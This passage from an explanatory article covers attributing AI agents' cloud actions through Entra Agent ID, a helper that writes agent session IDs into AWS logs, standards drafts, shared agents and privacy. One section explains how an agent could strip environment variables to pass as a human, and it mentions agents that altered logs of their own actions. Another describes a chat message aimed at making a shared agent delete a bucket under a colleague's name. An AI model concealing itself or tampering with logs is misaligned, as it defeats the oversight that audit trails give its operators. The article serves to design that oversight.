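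Agents from other companies can also use the system, and *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) describes two ways to connect them. In one, a small helper program called a sidecar runs beside the agent and obtains tokens for it, so the agent doesn't handle the credentials directly. In the other, called federation, Entra accepts proof of identity from the platform that runs the agent. Microsoft also gives developers instructions for checking an agent's token. If a service checks only that the token is valid and logs only the user, its logs won't show which agent acted.

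Entra Agent ID allows two controls that are impossible when Alice and her agent share a key. First, an administrator can block the agent from signing in without blocking Alice. Second, an administrator can set access rules for particular agents. Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* explains how to select the agents, the resources and the conditions for access. A company could therefore let Alice into a storage system but keep her agent out, provided the storage system relies on Entra for access.

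These systems need accurate records of who is responsible for each agent. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its service for managing them. It acknowledged that this raises the question of who owns each one. The owner is the person responsible for the agent's existence and settings, but may have nothing to do with a particular request.

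A directory can also show which agents are using borrowed identities. When Microsoft (2026) released Agent 365 in May, it promised that its Defender security software would link each agent on a computer to its associated identities and the cloud resources those identities can reach. With such a list for Alice's laptop, her employer could have seen beforehand that a coding agent could reach the storage bucket through her identity.

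### A cloud log with both names

Entra Agent ID works best when the agent requests its own token, but in Alice's case only the cloud tool at the end of the chain contacts the provider. Steele, whose log entry illustrated the late-2026 version of AWS's identity propagation, built his demonstration for agents like hers, which run on a developer's laptop. On Alice's Mac, it would work like this:

1. The agent starts the shell with an environment variable, a named piece of text that child processes normally inherit. Claude Code sets one called CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID, for example, and the agents Codex and Amp set similar ones. The build script and the cloud tool inherit it.
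2. The cloud tool needs credentials. Instead of reading a saved key, it runs Steele's helper program.
3. The helper finds the variable and learns which agent, and which session of that agent, led to the request.
4. The helper contacts the company's identity provider and proves that it is an unaltered copy of the real helper.
5. The provider issues a signed token with Alice's name, the agent's name, the session number and the laptop's serial number.
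6. The helper exchanges the token for temporary AWS credentials and gives them to the cloud tool.
7. The tool deletes the bucket, and CloudTrail records the details from the token.

Step 4 depends on App Attest, which Apple brought to the Mac with macOS 27. It lets a server check cryptographically that a statement came from an untampered copy of a particular program. Without this check, an agent could imitate the helper and claim that Alice had typed the command. The helper also identifies itself with a private key stored in the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the Mac's hardware, where no other program can use it.

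Steele also dealt with saved credentials, which can make an earlier sign-in look like approval for a later action. The helper encrypts the credentials it saves, so an agent can't simply read them from the disk. The encryption is tied to the role and to the result of the agent check, so credentials obtained when Alice was typing shouldn't work when the helper detects an agent.

Adapted to Alice's case and shortened, the log entry for the deletion might look like this:

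```
{
  "eventName": "DeleteBucket",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "onBehalfOf": {
      "subject": "alice",
      "subjectType": "user"
    },
    "transactionContext": {
      "IdentityProvider": {
        "agent": "amp",
        "agent_session": "T-01a2...",
        "device_serial": "J67W...",
        "agent_evidence": "env"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The session number is the most useful addition because it lets an investigator find the right transcript even if two copies of the agent were running at once. The investigator can then find Alice's request and the line from the notes, and compare them with the deletion. The last field records that the helper relied on an environment variable.

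Steele's example was a harmless command that reports which AWS identity is in use. An AI wrote all the code for the demonstration, and Steele hadn't reviewed it closely. The demonstration shows that the parts can work together, but not how often the helper would misclassify a person as an agent or an agent as a person.

### Agents that hide

Steele calls the detection "best-effort". A malicious agent could evade it by starting the cloud tool without the variables that reveal an agent and giving the process a different parent. He doesn't try to prevent this, because his aim is to improve everyday operations rather than lock down the laptop.

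App Attest can't fix this weakness. It shows that the genuine helper sent the report, but the helper takes its evidence from an environment that the agent controls. If the agent removes the variable, the helper will find nothing and attribute the action to a human. The helper can also attribute Alice's command to the agent if she types it in a shell that the agent left open, because the shell may still contain the agent's session number.

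This matters for an access rule Steele suggests, which would let a person read certain files but refuse the same request from an agent. The rule would stop an agent that behaves normally but not one that hides, because the helper treats a lack of evidence for an agent as evidence of a person. Steele thinks agents generally aren't malicious and don't try to hide, which is probably true of most coding sessions. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face worked hard to alter logs of their own actions, so a company shouldn't rely on such a rule for its most sensitive data.

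Requiring positive evidence that a person is present would be safer. Steele mentions that the helper could use Touch ID, the Mac's fingerprint check, before giving out credentials for sensitive roles. An agent couldn't get past that check by deleting a variable. It could still trigger the prompt while Alice is busy with something else, so the prompt would have to show what she was approving.

### Standards and drafts

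Steele's helper works with one cloud provider and one make of computer. If every company invents its own labels, investigators will have to translate between them to follow an action across services. NIST and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, are looking for common methods.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to build working examples from commercial products and publish a practical guide. The examples would cover telling agents from people, controlling what agents may do, linking them to the users they act for, and logging their actions. The project would also track where an agent's prompts and data came from. This is the most ambitious part, because a log that names only Alice and her agent doesn't show that the crucial line in the prompt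 came from a file of notes.

The paper is a draft from February 2026, open for public comment until April, and many of its questions are basic. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last for only one task, how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, and how to link its actions to a human authorisation. They limit the first project to agents inside companies and leave outside agents from untrusted sources for later, so the project would not cover an intruder like the one at Hugging Face.

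Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and a working group may adopt it and revise it for years before publication. In late 2026, the methods available to agents were at very different stages.

| Work | Stage | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and its token exchange, RFC 8693 | Published standards | Let software call a service for a user, with an optional "actor" |
| SPIFFE | Open standard from outside the IETF, already in use | Identifies a running service or job |
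| Verifiable actor chains, and a common format for actors | Early drafts | Would make a chain of actors easier to check |
| WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi System Environments) | IETF working group | Works on identities for software that spans several systems |
| AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) | Exploratory meeting | Discusses how to trace what agents do for others |
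| NIST's agent identity project | Draft proposal | Would show companies how to apply existing standards |

The last three IETF efforts in the table were active around IETF 127, a meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that identifying agents was one of the meeting's recurring themes. AUDIT met as a "Birds of a Feather" session, which the IETF uses to find out whether a subject deserves further work. A company that buys a product for tracing agents today can't assume the product follows an agreed standard.

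### If Alice lends the agent her credentials again

Separate identities work only if people use them. An agent with its own account can do less than Alice at first, because someone has to grant it each permission. If it fails to upload a file ten minutes before a deadline, Alice can ask an administrator to give the agent access or paste in her own key. Pasting in the key is quicker, but the cloud log will then record the agent's requests as hers again.

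Alice may also share a key without meaning to. The six folders that a Windows agent can open include Documents and Desktop, where many people keep their projects, and a project's settings file may contain a password or key. If the agent used that key, it would act under its own account on the laptop but as Alice in the cloud, and the two logs would show different names for the same action.

A company can reduce this risk by removing reusable keys. In Steele's design, the helper's private key stays in the hardware, so Alice can't copy it into a file or a chat. The company would also have to cancel the keys she already has, because a script that finds an old one can bypass the helper. MXC can keep an agent away from where keys are usually stored, and a provider can refuse requests that use a long-lived key for important operations.

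These measures prevent copying, but an agent doesn't need a key if Alice signs in and lets it use the open session, for example by operating her web browser. The best protection is probably to make the agent's own identity convenient enough that she has no reason to lend hers, for example by letting her grant the agent access to one bucket for one hour.

### One agent, many requesters

Suppose Alice's team shares an agent that answers requests in a group chat and has its own account, "team-agent". Alice asks it for a list of storage buckets, Bob asks it to delete one, and a schedule triggers a nightly report. All three jobs appear in the log under "team-agent". Alice's agent on her laptop had an obvious user, but if the log records only the shared agent's account name, it doesn't narrow the requester down to one person.

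Like a web server that answers many visitors, the team agent needs to distinguish between the people making requests, for example by using a fresh credential for each person. When it works for Bob, its token should identify Bob as the subject and the agent as the actor, which token exchange allows. The storage service can then check Bob's permissions and record both names. The nightly report should use the agent's own authority, and its records should name whoever created the schedule.

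The agent's runtime must choose the right token, which is harder than it is for a web server. If Alice and Bob write in the same conversation, the model receives both their messages as one body of text. Bob could write, "When Alice next asks for something, delete the old bucket too." If the runtime attached the token of the last person to write, the agent would delete the bucket under Alice's name. A separate conversation for each requester would prevent this particular mistake, but make the agent less useful to a team that wants to work with it together.

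### The program and the copy

An agent's name can refer to a product or to one running copy of it. If a thousand developers use the same coding agent, an investigator can learn almost nothing from the product's name about which of them was involved. The distinction came up at IETF 127, where the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the identifiers OAuth gives to client software. Flanagan writes that people haven't always been precise about whether such an identifier refers to the software or to one instance of it.

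Separate identities matter more when agents create sub-agents. Suppose Alice's agent creates one sub-agent to sort documents and another to clean up storage. They may use the same program, model and laptop. If both use the parent's identity, the provider can't stop the clean-up without also stopping the sorting, and its log can't show which sub-agent deleted the bucket.

Each sub-agent could have its own short-lived identity, linked to the agent that created it. Steele's session number is a simple version of this, since it identifies one thread of an agent's work and not just the product. Someone also has to keep the list that connects each sub-agent to its parent after both have finished. OpenClaw may delete its list within about an hour, which would leave an investigator with a sub-agent's identity but no way to link it to its parent.

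More detail about agents isn't always useful. Flanagan points out that the software's name is little help in deciding whether to allow an action, and that not every party to a transaction needs to know about every sub-agent. A storage service may need only the permission for the deletion, a way to cancel it, and a reference that the company can look up later.

### Exposing the person behind the agent

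Better labels can also reveal too much about the user. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent to find a flight. The airline may already learn from ordinary browsing that the person wants to travel, but the instructions to the agent might also reveal a medical condition, a limited budget, and a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. Others might use agents to look for affordable housing, or because a disability makes websites hard to use.

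No single company needs all this information, but several could piece it together if the agent used the same identifier everywhere. Software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user, but the details that make the agent trustworthy might reveal who the user is. For example, the laptop's serial number in Steele's log entry is useful to Alice's employer, which owns the laptop and already knows her name. If her agent sent the same number to a clinic, a shop and a recruitment site, they could work out that they were dealing with the same person.

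Flanagan's answer separates authority from identity, so a service can check that an agent may perform an action without necessarily learning who gave it permission. For example, when Alice's agent wants to delete a bucket, her employer could give it a signed token with the following contents.

| Content of the token | Example |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Alice's employer |
| Permitted action | Delete the bucket "old-test" |
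| Expiry | 15:00 today |
| Reference | 7F3A |

The provider could check the employer's signature and carry out the deletion without learning Alice's name. Her employer would keep a private record that 7F3A stood for Alice and a particular session of her agent. To prevent services from linking their records of Alice, the employer would use a different reference for each service. OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in, already lets an identity provider give each service a different identifier for the same user.

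This moves the evidence about Alice from the provider to her employer. If the deletion turns out to be a mistake, the employer can look up the reference itself. A stranger harmed by the agent has to ask the employer, which may refuse or may have deleted the record. For a private individual, some other organisation would have to issue the token, and it would learn a lot about what that person's agents do.
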